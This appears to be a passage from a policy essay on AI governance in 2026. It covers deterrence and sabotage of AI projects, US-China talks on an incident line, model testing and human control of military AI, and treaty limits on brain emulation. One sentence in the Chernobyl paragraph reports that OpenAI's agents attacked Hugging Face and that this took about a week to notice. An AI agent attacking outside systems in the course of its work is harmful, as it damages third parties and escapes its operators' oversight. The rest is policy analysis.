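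*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing but points out serious limits. The threat could lead to war. Deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while but is unlikely to halt AI progress permanently. And if developers made their systems very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Better data-centre security, which almost everyone worried about stolen model weights wants, could therefore make this kind of deterrence more violent.

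Past sabotage of nuclear programmes mostly delayed them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting more people and money into its secret enrichment programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An attack on a large AI data centre might delay a developer by up to two years, roughly the time it takes to build a replacement. But a developer with 20 other sites and copies of its model weights elsewhere might lose only a few weeks.

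Deterrence can support a treaty by threatening consequences for states that break it. If states rely on deterrence instead of a treaty, each government must decide alone when a rival has gone too far, and some will decide badly.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for global cooperation as well as coordination between companies. Later that month Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for a line on which the two governments could warn each other of AI incidents. The governments agreed to hold further talks by November in what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree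 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. That could make both countries' models safer without either having to trust the other, because a government can use a better test regardless of what its rival does.

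The planned US-China AI incident line needs more preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree how bad an incident must be before one country warns the other. He suggests that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, expects the line to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

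A government may be slow to report an accident that embarrasses it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell other countries until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states had adopted a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents, which suggests that they can agree on such rules quickly after a disaster. But an AI incident releases no radiation for other countries to detect, and in July OpenAI itself took about a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

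Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to involve a human in every major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China was more cautious, as its foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

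TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored. In terms of the two-state example, the chance of detecting a violation is close to zero. The promise may hold in peacetime anyway, since no leader wants a machine to start a war. But in a crisis, a commander who believed the other side's machines could act within seconds would have a strong reason to break it.

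Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of position, because he had previously argued that regulation would help China catch up. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, more of the hardware American developers use will stay within reach of American courts and inspectors, which would make it easier for the United States to keep any promise about how developers use it.

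Rivalry continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel there that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allowed, according to VOA. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to think it can catch up. The race model suggests that this position is unfavourable because a narrow lead gives the leader little room for caution, and pausing would mean giving up an advantage it still has.

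The United States and China set the next round of their AI talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump said Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Other countries have little reason to expect much from the summit itself. In July, sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

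Test-sharing, an incident line and human control of weapons fall far short of a limit on how capable AI may become, but they might prepare states for one. Officials who have exchanged test results and handled a few false alarms together will know whom to call and have some idea of whether the other side tells the truth. In nuclear arms control, Washington and Moscow similarly set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit their missiles.

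### Treaties and emulated people

The draft treaties mainly limit AI training and chips, and the talks between Washington and Beijing concern AI models. These limits are poorly suited to an emulation of a human brain. Running one would probably take thousands of chips, so the register that Scher and colleagues propose would reveal the computers, but inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would not find one. A lawyer could still argue that running an emulated scientist at 1,000 times human speed counts as research towards superintelligence. The limits would not affect the laboratories that preserve, slice and map the brain.

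An agreement on emulation might be easier to reach now than later, because no state is close enough to expect a large gain from cheating. It would also attract less attention for the same reason. Negotiators would have to separate emulation from brain research that nearly everyone supports, and an attempt to ban human cloning failed over a similar distinction. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against cloning babies, which hardly any government wanted to allow. The United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, and neither group would give way. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, with 84 states in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining.
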